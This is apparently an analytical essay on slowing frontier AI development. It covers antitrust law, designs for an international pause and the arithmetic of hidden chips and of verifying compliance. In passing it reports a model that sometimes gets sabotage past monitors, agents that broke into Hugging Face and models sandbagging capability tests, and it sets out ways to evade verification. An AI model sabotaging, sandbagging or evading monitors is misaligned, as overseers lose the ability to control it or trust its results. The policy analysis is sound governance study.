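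A national rule solves the problem among American companies because it binds them all. Amodei thinks they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers, so the United States could lose its lead if it paused for longer. The AI Futures Project replies that an American slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer new methods to steal. That is plausible, but the effect would shrink the longer the pause went on. According to Observer, China has also voiced concern that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated effort to stop it from catching up.

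### Antitrust law

American companies cannot simply agree among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to release nothing new for six months, their customers would lose the better products that competition would have brought, and a court could treat the agreement like a cartel's agreement to limit supply.

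Companies that agree to slow down might violate antitrust law even if their motives are good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public.

Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. He still wants companies to set standards together while Congress works on a law, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A common test for dangerous behaviour carries much less legal risk than a common release date, because it still leaves each company to decide how fast to work.

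The objection affects the two November plans differently. Each company can independently delay its own training and invite evaluators in under a separate contract. A waiting period set by Congress is also safe, since the companies would be obeying a law. Altman and Brockman's plan is more exposed because developers would work together on shared limits, with no specific role for government. Congress could protect such an agreement with a narrow exemption, ideally one that required the agreement's text to be public and banned any discussion of prices.

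### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

Established companies often welcome regulation that they can afford and newcomers cannot. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that under Amodei's plan, companies with many lawyers would write the rules and use them to keep newcomers out. He also objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but doesn't address aligning the officials who could shut it down.

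The June order against Anthropic's models shows that his worry about officials is well founded. Any agency with the power to block training would need to publish its criteria, and its decisions would need to be open to quick appeal in court.

The complaint about competition is only partly right. Amodei's law would not apply to small companies until they came close to the frontier. A waiting period would hurt the leader most, because it applies to models significantly more capable than existing ones, and a follower could use the time to catch up. Critics cannot easily claim both that pacing gives rivals the lead and that it keeps rivals from competing, unless they mean different rivals.

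Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas, and would keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they followed every rule. A company seeking protection would be expected to oppose both policies.

The details could still shut newcomers out. A start-up training its first model has no customers, so it could not spend 70% of its compute on serving them. A threshold that required years of safety records would also exclude start-ups. Congress could exempt companies below a certain size from the rules on compute shares and publish the required tests so that anyone could prepare for them. The exemption would have to end before a company reached the frontier, because a small company's model could be as dangerous as a large company's.

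## Designs for an international pause

A country that pauses alone gives everyone else a chance to catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China also paused but no other country did, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

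The most detailed plans for a pause start with an agreement between the United States and China and then bring in other countries. Neither government has accepted one. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 8 September that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) reports that Chinese researchers responded to the November proposals by Altman and Amodei by calling for targeted safeguards instead.

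### A ceiling on training runs

Scher and his co-authors work for MIRI, and their draft treaty turns the global halt that MIRI wants into specific rules. It divides training runs into three groups:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval, and officials monitor the run.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone can train a model without asking.

Both limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would forbid anyone from repeating that run. The H100, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit, performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a run of 10^24 operations at half capacity takes about 560,000 chip-hours. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that run costs a little over $1 million. Many start-ups and some universities can afford that, so the ban would reach well beyond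 the frontier companies. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and they think too high a limit could be disastrous.

People could still use today's AI, but nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full capacity they would take two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a small private cluster could hardly break the ban. But they would take only a week to perform 10^22, so the approval rule for medium-sized runs would rely heavily on people being honest.

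The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement. Other countries would get security and access to AI infrastructure if they joined, and might face sanctions if they refused. As a last resort, the coalition could disrupt a project that was heading for superintelligence. A council of two can change the rules quickly, which matters when the technology changes every few months, but every other country would have to follow limits set by two rivals.

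Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. They concede that it would end the United States' lead, hold back useful AI, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

Part of the plan is already out of date. The draft is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, but frontier models in late 2026 already speed up that research. The models that people could keep using would therefore help anyone who wanted to do forbidden work.

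### Slow progress, then a stop at expert level

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a study of how long such deals can last, summarises the timetable. The two governments agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training happens only in audited clusters. Researchers must work in the open.

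AI keeps improving until 2035, but much more slowly than in a race. Countries continue to build data centres while the rules hold back improvements in algorithms, so most of the progress comes from added compute. This helps with verification, because inspectors can measure data centres far more easily than algorithmic advances. Countries would also get more of the economic benefits of AI than under MIRI's draft. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers".

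Pausing at a high capability level is risky but could help alignment research. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that because models help to build their successors, going from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous capabilities takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. A pause at a high level therefore leaves less time to catch anyone who violates it. An AI system as good as the best human researchers could do most of the work of designing a better one. It could also spend five years on alignment research, which weaker systems could not do nearly as well. That benefit depends on people being able to tell good alignment research from bad.

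*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if compute keeps growing during a pause, a secret project would need less and less time to match the best models allowed, even if everyone has obeyed the pause so far. Suppose a government could divert 1% of its chips, and would need ten years to train a model better than any allowed with them. If its total compute doubled every year, 1% would be enough to do this in 15 months after three years of growth. In the paper's model, halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation going for about 32 months, a little over half of the five years that Plan A needs.

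The scenario includes a longer alternative, Plan S, which one reader describes as an attempt to gain more than 25 years. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Someone at Lightcone, which worked on the scenario, prefers a version that restricts the supply of compute and lets algorithms improve. He thinks this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Restricting compute would remove much of the problem with secret projects, because the 1% would stop growing.

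### Stopping the supply of training chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed what they call a hardwired pause. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making "inference-only" chips. Three of the researchers, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain the plan in an article for Mint.

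To train a model, a chip has to run it, work out how each parameter contributed to the error, and change the parameters. Inference needs only the first step. An inference-only chip would lack the operations for the other two or perform them too slowly to be useful. Some designs go further and build one approved model's parameters into the circuits, so the chip can't run anything else.

The restriction to approved models matters as much as the missing operations. Engineers can train a model using inference alone, by running many slightly altered copies and keeping the changes that help. This is very inefficient, but a country with millions of fast inference chips might try it. Chips that run only approved models would prevent this, because they would not run the altered copies.

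Existing chips would do inference under supervision until the new ones were ready, and governments would then phase out the old chips. Scientists could still train models in internationally governed "scientific preserves", as long as they declared what they were doing. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Their plan assumes that the United States and China each want to pause if they can be sure the other is pausing too.

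The plan relies on the same few chip suppliers as export controls do. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, also considers a complete halt to chip production feasible. It judges that nobody can build a factory for frontier chips in secret today.

The hardwired pause would take longer to undo than the other designs. A government that quit a treaty on training limits could start a forbidden run the next day on the chips it already had. But if it had spent years replacing those chips with inference-only ones, it would first have to make or buy new hardware.

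However, the plan would also lock in the faults of today's models, because developers repair a model partly by retraining it and could not retrain one built into a chip. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can sometimes get sabotage past monitors. A country that filled its data centres with Astra chips would have that problem until it replaced the chips, although it could put filters around the model. The three authors also warn that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

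### The designs compared

| | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Frontier development beyond the level of top human experts, from 2035 | Making chips that can train frontier models |
| What it allows | Using current AI, and smaller training runs | Slow progress until 2035, and training in audited clusters | Using approved models, and declared research in scientific preserves |
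| Who joins first | United States and China | United States and China | United States and China |
| How long it lasts | Possibly decades | Five years, after six years of slow progress | About ten years, perhaps longer |
| How it ends | When alignment methods and controls on misuse are good enough and a global project is in place | Development restarts in 2040 | When the term runs out |
| Biggest weakness | Better algorithms make runs below the ceiling more dangerous | A secret project could overtake the frozen frontier quickly | Governments may fail to find enough of the existing chips |

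Plan A would disrupt the AI industry least in its early years, and MIRI's draft would disrupt it most. The ranking is roughly reversed for danger during the pause, because Plan A's pause would start with far more capable systems and far more compute.

### How better algorithms weaken the limits

Frontier training now takes far more computation than MIRI's ceiling allows. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian says that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, that is at least 10^27 operations at full capacity, or a thousand times MIRI's ceiling.

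If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, as it has recently, a legal run could produce another Astra after about 6.3 years. If restrictions on research slowed the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, that would take 17 years. A halt that lasts for decades therefore depends on the research limits at least as much as on the ceiling. The council could also lower the ceiling, but this would prohibit more and more harmless projects.

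The same arithmetic applies to the hardwired pause. Someone who had hidden 2,000 training-capable chips, about a fiftieth of the number used for Astra, could match Astra in the same training time after 3.6 years if algorithms improved threefold each year, or after nearly ten years if they improved 1.5-fold. The plan's ten-year estimate looks reasonable only if algorithms improve much more slowly than they have been, or if very few chips are hidden.

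Plan A defines its pause by what AI can do, so better algorithms don't make the limit obsolete. But governments would need tests that could detect when a model had reached the level of top experts, and a model that deliberately underperformed on those tests could exceed the limit unnoticed.

Developers can also get around a training limit by using more computation at inference. They can have a model answer the same question many times and pick the best answer, give it longer to reason, or combine many copies into a team of agents. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that such methods can raise a model trained with less than 10^25 operations to frontier-level performance. This is a problem for any design that leaves inference unrestricted, and it may be most serious for the hardwired pause, which would produce large numbers of very efficient inference chips. Still, extra inference probably can't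 give a weak model every ability of a much stronger one, and governments would at least know which models people were running.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Governments can monitor a handful of chip factories much more easily than they can find millions of chips already sold. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reaches the same conclusion. It adds that untracked chips make other problems worse, because they give anyone violating a pause more hardware for spreading a training run over many sites or testing better algorithms.

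Fithian is optimistic about finding them. A company that buys $10 million worth of chips has receipts, and it reports the purchase to the tax authorities to deduct the cost. He also says that China as a whole has less AI hardware than OpenAI, so a secret Chinese project that advanced the frontier would have to use a large part of the country's chips.

The paper trail is weakest for the chips a census most needs to find. Smugglers who sold restricted chips to Chinese buyers had every reason to avoid leaving records, and a secret military project doesn't need to claim tax deductions for its chips. If the world had 10 million training-capable chips and governments registered 98% of them, the 200,000 missing chips would be twice Fithian's figure for Astra. They would be far less dangerous scattered among thousands of owners than collected by one government, so a census should concentrate on large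 holdings and on states with the means to hide them.

Under MIRI's draft, intelligence agencies and police would look for chips using sales records, electricity use, short-notice inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Missing chips would remain a threat for as long as they worked. The hardwired pause has the same problem at first, but the problem shrinks as training-capable chips wear out, because no factory makes new ones.

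### Which research to forbid

Restrictions on research would be the hardest to write. An engineer who finds a cheaper way to train a model that reads X-rays may also have found a cheaper way to train a language model. A method for running existing models more efficiently can free chips for a secret project. Even alignment research can make models more capable. MIRI's draft covers only research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, but officials would have to decide what falls into these categories.

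*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests checking that the code on monitored chips uses only algorithms that are already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. AI classifiers could also read what people ask models to do and flag forbidden research. Neither check works on chips that nobody monitors. The classifiers would give high confidence only if governments monitored virtually all of the relevant clusters, because inference needs relatively few chips.

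Supporters of a pause disagree sharply about whether AI research should be published. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement fears that researchers will find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make superintelligence possible on modest hardware. He wants to restrict AI research to people with security clearances and punish them for sharing results, much as the United States restricted publication on radar and nuclear weapons. Plan A would do nearly the opposite and make the ideas public.

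Secrecy could slow the spread of a dangerous new algorithm, but another commenter pointed out that if Chinese and American officials learned of it while supervising each other's laboratories, each government could run it without the other knowing. Openness would not prevent that either, but it would let outside researchers anticipate the danger and judge whether a developer's safety claims were sound. A member of the AI Futures Project gave this as a reason not to restrict what researchers can say to each other.

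Whether a pause can rely on limiting compute depends largely on where better algorithms come from. A third commenter claims that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute. If that is right, governments could slow most of it by limiting big experiments, and would have little need to censor papers. But if a small team with a new idea could produce a big jump, no limit on data centres would be enough. MIRI's draft gives more weight to that possibility than the hardwired pause does.

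### How a pause ends

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies how governments might end an agreement of this kind. He examines treaties on nuclear weapons, missiles, warships, biological weapons, climate change and the ozone layer. None of them sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

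An AI pause needs more than that, because most of its supporters want to build powerful AI eventually. Finke distinguishes between relaxing an agreement, for example by raising the compute limit, and ending it. He judges each possible condition by how well it tracks the danger (accuracy), how easily everyone can see that it is met (verifiability), how much freedom it leaves each country (sovereignty) and whether similar treaties have used it successfully (precedent).

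| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
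| Rules to be agreed later | – | – | High | Medium |

Progress in safety is the condition that best tracks the danger, but it is hard to measure. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. No tester succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that accepted the original test as proof of safety would have relaxed its limits too early.

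His "medium" rating for the accuracy of an incident-free record seems too high. As he points out, a lack of accidents with weak models during a pause is little evidence of how the stronger models that follow would behave. A country or company that wanted the pause to continue could also stage an incident.

Finke recommends a pause of five years. During the pause, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and disruption to society. The members would have to agree to the conditions, and if they couldn't, they could extend the pause by two years or let it end. Any member could withdraw after an extraordinary event by giving four months' notice. He chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up.

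MIRI's draft puts the burden of proof on those who want to end the pause. Finke reports that its conditions for doing so include an established consensus that alignment methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious global project that every member can monitor. If each of these three conditions independently had a 50% chance of being met within 20 years, the chance of all three being met would be one in eight.

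The default therefore matters as much as the conditions. Under Finke's plan, a government that wants to race can refuse every proposed condition and wait for the five years to run out. Under MIRI's plan, a government that is content with the halt can always say that the evidence is not yet good enough. If the chance of extinction is high, halting for too long is less dangerous than resuming too early, but a government that feels trapped may cheat or withdraw, and the other members could do little to stop a superpower.

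A pause with no stated end could also become permanent without anyone choosing that. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that ending a long pause would cause a sudden jump in capabilities, and that people who can see the jump coming may keep extending the pause. Each extension would make restarting more frightening, because the jump would be larger. For example, if compute doubles every year for five years while algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, developers could restart with about 240 times the effective compute they had when they stopped.

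This matters to people who think a permanent ban would be a terrible loss, since safe superintelligence might cure diseases or prevent other catastrophes. It also gives sceptical governments a reason not to sign.

Raising the limit in steps would make the jump smaller. An agreement could allow runs of 3 × 10^24 operations, test the resulting models for a year, and move on to 10^25 only if nothing went wrong. Finke imagines gradual increases like this. The hardwired pause would come close to such a gradual increase automatically, because developers would have to wait for factories to produce training chips again.

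### Building the ability to halt first

Governments that are not ready to pause could still build the "off switch" that MIRI recommends. MIRI's draft agreement includes a plan for reaching the full halt in stages, starting from current policy. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) explains that authorities may need to restrict inference as well as training, for instance to stop out-of-control AI systems that are doing AI research. A ban on training would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were already running.

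The main argument for starting now is that some preparations will soon be impossible. *The Closing Window* sorts the ways governments could lose control by how hard each would be to reverse. Governments could undo the political influence of AI companies. They would find it difficult to track chip production again once it had spread to many factories. If somebody released AI systems that could survive and act on their own, regaining control would be almost impossible.

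Some supporters of a slowdown worry that talk of preparation will become an excuse for delay. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that the United States and China could put human inspectors inside each other's frontier companies, without waiting years for new monitoring technology. Inspections are compatible with longer-term preparation, since inspectors could start work within months while governments counted chips and improved the monitoring equipment.

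A conditional treaty goes further than an off switch because governments agree in advance on when to use it. Scholefield and colleagues proposed one in 2025. Developers training models above a compute threshold would have to accept strict oversight, and an international network of AI safety institutes would audit their models, security and management. The institutes could order a pause if they found the risk unacceptable.

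Governments that doubt the danger may find a conditional treaty easier to sign, because if they are right, the pause is never triggered and they give up very little. But the treaty fails if the test that triggers the pause misses the danger. A developer close to the trigger would also have a reason to hurry, or to report results that looked better than they were.

The trigger for a pause has to come early enough to leave time to organise the halt. Suppose developers would normally need a year to get from the trigger to a dangerous system, but AI assistance doubles the speed of their research, so they would need only six months. A halt that took eight months to organise would come too late, even if the test for the trigger had worked perfectly. A register of chips and an agreed inspection procedure would shorten the eight months, whatever the trigger was.

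Holliday told Nautilus that the hardest part of a pause may be finding the political will, but that this could change within months if AI-enabled cyberattacks began to cripple important infrastructure. Governments that began negotiating only then would probably choose whichever restrictions they could impose fastest, such as switching off data centres, and might have no agreed way to turn them back on.

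## How compliance with an international pause could be checked

Every government in a pause would want evidence that the others were complying. Inspectors would need to establish where AI chips are, what they are computing, and whether anyone is doing forbidden research at unmonitored sites.

Scher and Thiergart surveyed verification methods in late 2024, with a focus on the hardest case, in which a rich and competent government is trying to cheat. They think governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, because data centre inspections can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. But they assume that leaders on both sides badly want the agreement, and they say the vast majority of the methods need years of research before they can be used.

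Companies already have to report on their own models under rules in the EU, the United States and China, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board says such reports don't replace outside checks.

### Production records and registries

A chip registry would record how many chips each factory makes and track each one to its buyer. Under Plan A, factories, buyers and data centres would all register with their government and accept inspections, and a buyer would need permission to resell, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates registries highly for checking compliance with a treaty because they resemble the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium and plutonium.

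Parts of a system for tracking chips already exist. Manufacturers keep sales records, and the American export rules of January 2026 require chipmakers to identify their customers and certify the physical security of those customers' own customers. There is no international register yet, or a reliable count of the chips sold before tracking began.

A registry shows who should have a chip, but the chip may have been moved since it was registered. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests asking buyers, at random and at short notice, to return specific chips. A buyer who had passed them on would struggle to comply. The paper classes this method as novel, so nobody knows how well it would work at scale.

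Registries would normally cover only specialised AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open whether someone could use consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors to break an agreement. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, and Astral Codex Ten concludes that no government could organise that in secret.

### How many chips would be left over

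The AI Futures Project expects governments to find 98.5% of existing AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario. How much the remaining 1.5% matters depends on the size of the world's stock. Suppose it is equivalent to 20 million H100s:

untracked chips = 20,000,000 × (1 − 0.985) = 300,000

Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. If it used 100,000 chips that performed like H100s, the untracked chips could repeat the run in six to nine weeks.

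| World stock when the count begins (H100 equivalents) | Untracked if governments find 98.5% | Share they must find to leave fewer than 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 150,000 | More than 99% |
| 20 million | 300,000 | More than 99.5% |
| 200 million | 3 million | More than 99.95% |

Factories could register new chips as they made them, so most of the chips missing from a registry would be ones sold before it began. If the registry began when 20 million chips had been sold instead of 200 million, a tenth as many would be missing, assuming the same share could not be traced.

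The example is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that one project has every missing chip, when many would be broken or scattered among small owners. OpenAI also probably used newer chips than the H100. If each did the work of 2.5 H100s, the run needed the equivalent of 250,000 H100s, and the 300,000 missing chips would only just be enough.

Astral Codex Ten also applies the 98.5% to China's chips alone. If China owned 3 million of the 20 million chips, the remaining 1.5% would be 45,000, and another Astra run on them would take 9 to 13 months. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, cites a colleague's median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. In this example, that would be 100,000 chips, the number the Astra run is assumed to have used.

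Counting chips does even less to enforce the low limit of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft agreement. A training run of that size takes about 560,000 chip-hours on H100s at half capacity, so 1,000 hidden chips could finish it in 23 days. To leave fewer than 1,000 of 20 million chips hidden, governments would have to find more than 99.995% of them. No realistic census would be that complete, so MIRI's draft has to rely on intelligence agencies and informants to find the rest.

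### Looking for undeclared data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide because satellites can photograph their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and electricity companies know how much power they use. An Nvidia H100 chip draws very roughly 1.4 kilowatts once its server and cooling are included, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, enough for a small city. A site with 5,000 chips needs about 7 megawatts, which many factories also use. Eight chips need about 11 kilowatts, as much as a home charger for an electric car.

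Governments already have satellites that could look for undeclared data centres, and arms control treaties since the 1970s have let each side monitor the other from space without interference. Satellite monitoring would probably work well for frontier-sized data centres, but it becomes much less reliable as sites get smaller, because modest power use doesn't show that a customer is running AI. Searching for data centres is therefore most useful as a check on the chip registry. If factory records show 50,000 more chips than the declared data centres hold, investigators know roughly how many they are looking for.

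### Inspecting declared sites

The best-established method is on-site inspection, in which inspectors count the chips and install cameras. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also considers inspection by video, which intrudes mainly during installation but gives inspectors less freedom to look around.

Inspectors also need access to undeclared sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, which can't refuse. No member has used this power since the treaty took effect in 1997. The power may still deter cheating. But a similar one in an AI treaty might also go unused, because demanding an inspection amounts to accusing another government of lying.

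### Checking what declared chips compute

Counting chips doesn't show whether their owner is using them to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Distinguishing these uses is the hardest technical part of verification, and most of the unfinished research is about it.

Power meters would be the least intrusive check. They could help distinguish training from inference because the two use electricity in different patterns. Scher and Thiergart doubt that meters alone would catch a government disguising one as the other. The readings would be more useful if inspectors could see the code for a while and learn what each kind of work looks like on those machines.

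Inspectors could limit how much data passes between chips. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its parameters, while chips that answer questions mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. At 10 megabytes a second, sending a full update to a trillion-parameter model out of the group would take about 28 hours, assuming one byte per parameter, while sending a 1,000-word answer would take less than a thousandth of a second.

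A limit on data transfer needs only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't have to read any code. But engineers keep finding ways to train AI models with less communication, so the limit might have to get tighter over time. It could also interfere with legitimate services that send out a lot of data, such as video generation.

A data centre could also log what every chip did. Inspectors would confirm as much of the log as they could, and the owner would then have to show that the unconfirmed chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. Fifty thousand H100s provide 36 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors confirmed 98% of them, 720,000 would remain, which is more than the 560,000 needed to reach MIRI's ceiling. A run like Astra's, on 100,000 chips for at least four months, would need about 290 million chip-hours or more, so this data centre could not complete one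 in a month even if inspectors confirmed nothing. A low ceiling is therefore much harder to verify than a high one.

To check the log, inspectors would rerun the work recorded in a random sample of entries on other machines and compare the results. If 1% of the entries were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false entry, however long the log was. If only 0.1% were false, the chance would fall to 26%.

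The owner of an AI cluster must not be able to rewrite the log of its activity. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. The devices would compute hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data, for everything going in or out. Auditors could later pick a hash and require the owner to send the matching data to a protected facility, which would check that the work was allowed. The method depends on finding every cable, and the devices must also block hidden signals that a hash would miss.

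Another approach is to attach a tamper-resistant processor to each chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the work the owner declared, or control which other chips the chip can communicate with. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), such hardware could report how much compute or which data a training run used while protecting the developer's secrets.

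The reports would have to be fairly detailed. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals, such as the compute used for a run or the split between training and inference, are not enough to rule out secret development. A model trained within its compute limit could still learn to do something the rules forbid.

Estimates of when these checks will be ready differ. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of the tamper-resistant processor in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years with a serious effort. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology in Plan A would take one to two years. But in mid-2026 *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* still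 listed checks on chip use among the methods that need significant research, so there is some reason to doubt the optimistic estimates.

Plan A's pause would begin when models reached a certain level of ability, so inspectors would also need to know that they were testing the right model. Some Nvidia chips have a protected mode that could be used to run only code approved by both sides and to keep each side's data hidden from the other. Inspectors might also be able to use it to prove that the model they tested was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure against a determined government. The mode also wouldn't help if a model deliberately underperformed on the tests.

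### Whistleblowers and interviews

People inside a secret project can report things that satellites and power meters don't detect, and governments could set up reporting channels immediately. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests similar rewards for reporting a secret AI project, with anonymous channels and asylum for the whistleblower's family.

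The size of the project matters a great deal. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others:

chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.99^n

The chance is over 99% with 500 people, about 39% with 50, and less than 10% with 10. The true figures could be much lower, because a government would also choose people it trusted and frighten the rest. If AI agents did most of the research, a secret project would need fewer people, so this method would become less effective as the danger grew.

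Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at chemical plants. Adding lie detector tests would be of doubtful value. The CIA requires them for all its staff, but scientists have never established that they work reliably for screening. A suspicious result might justify further investigation, but it would hardly justify an accusation.

### Why research is harder to check than hardware

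A frontier training run needs a very large building full of equipment, but developing an idea that makes the next run cheaper may need very little. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a 2025 study by Barnett, which found that developers had produced about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

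A group with half of the ideas won't necessarily make half of the progress. Many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which ones work, and some of the most important advances help only at large scale. This fits the claim, made in the debate over Plan A, that most algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If this is true, a secret group could collect promising ideas but would have trouble telling which of them mattered.

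Inspectors checking research would also have no physical objects to count, so they would have to judge what an experiment was for, often before anyone knew where it would lead.

The task is more manageable because the people able to advance the frontier probably number in the tens of thousands, which is few enough to keep track of, and most would obey a law. The paper offers a guess, labeled as speculative, that criminal penalties would cut the effort going into such research to 1–10% of its earlier level.

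Automating AI research could undo much of that advantage. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project needs chips and a copy of a capable model, and inspectors lose most of the people they could have interviewed. But reading everything AI agents write raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading everything people write.

The paper lists 28 possible methods. Known AI companies could register their research plans in advance, and AI reviewers could read their code and report only suspected violations. Inspectors could also test new models for gains in ability that the permitted methods and compute don't explain. They could use an unexplained gain to decide where to look, but it wouldn't prove a violation by itself, since nobody can predict very well what a training run will produce.

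None of this works for a data centre that inspectors don't know about. The paper calls this the most difficult problem and presents whistleblowers and ordinary spying as more promising ways to detect secret projects.

Some of the 28 methods are very intrusive, such as monitoring software on researchers' computers, bans on personal phones at work, and sting operations against people willing to join a secret project. The paper warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression.

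Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's chip rules to American rules on addictive medicines to answer the charge that the plan would create a surveillance state. Factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections under the medicine rules, but most other people hardly notice them. The comparison is fair for chips, but it is a much weaker defense of a treaty that restricts research, because inspectors would have to watch what particular people read, write and test.

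### Foreign inspectors inside AI companies

In AI Frontiers, Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety propose that the United States and China put inspectors inside each other's AI companies, which they call whole-lab inspection. The inspectors could walk around the offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, code and records of what the chips were doing, but they could not change anything.

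Much of the monitoring already exists, because companies log their experiments and many record employees' screens and keystrokes to gather training data. Inspectors could use AI agents to search these records for possible violations. They could then enforce rules that can't be checked by counting chips, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work without supervision, or a ban on agents starting training runs. Choussat and Khoja think this could gain years to develop better technology.

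There are good precedents for resident inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed them at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But those inspectors work for the same government that licenses the plants. Inspectors from a rival power would meet far more resistance than even the outside evaluators whose limited access Mowshowitz complains about.

Access to records also doesn't guarantee that inspectors will understand them in time. OpenAI could read all its own logs but took about a week to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its agents. A secret military laboratory would not be on the inspectors' list, so the proposal still depends on chip records to show that no large project is missing from it.

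### Secrets that inspections could expose

An inspector who can confirm that a company isn't using a new training method will probably learn which methods it does use. Military data centres hold more sensitive material, including intelligence and war plans. Governments could exempt these sites from inspection, but that would create an obvious place to break the agreement.

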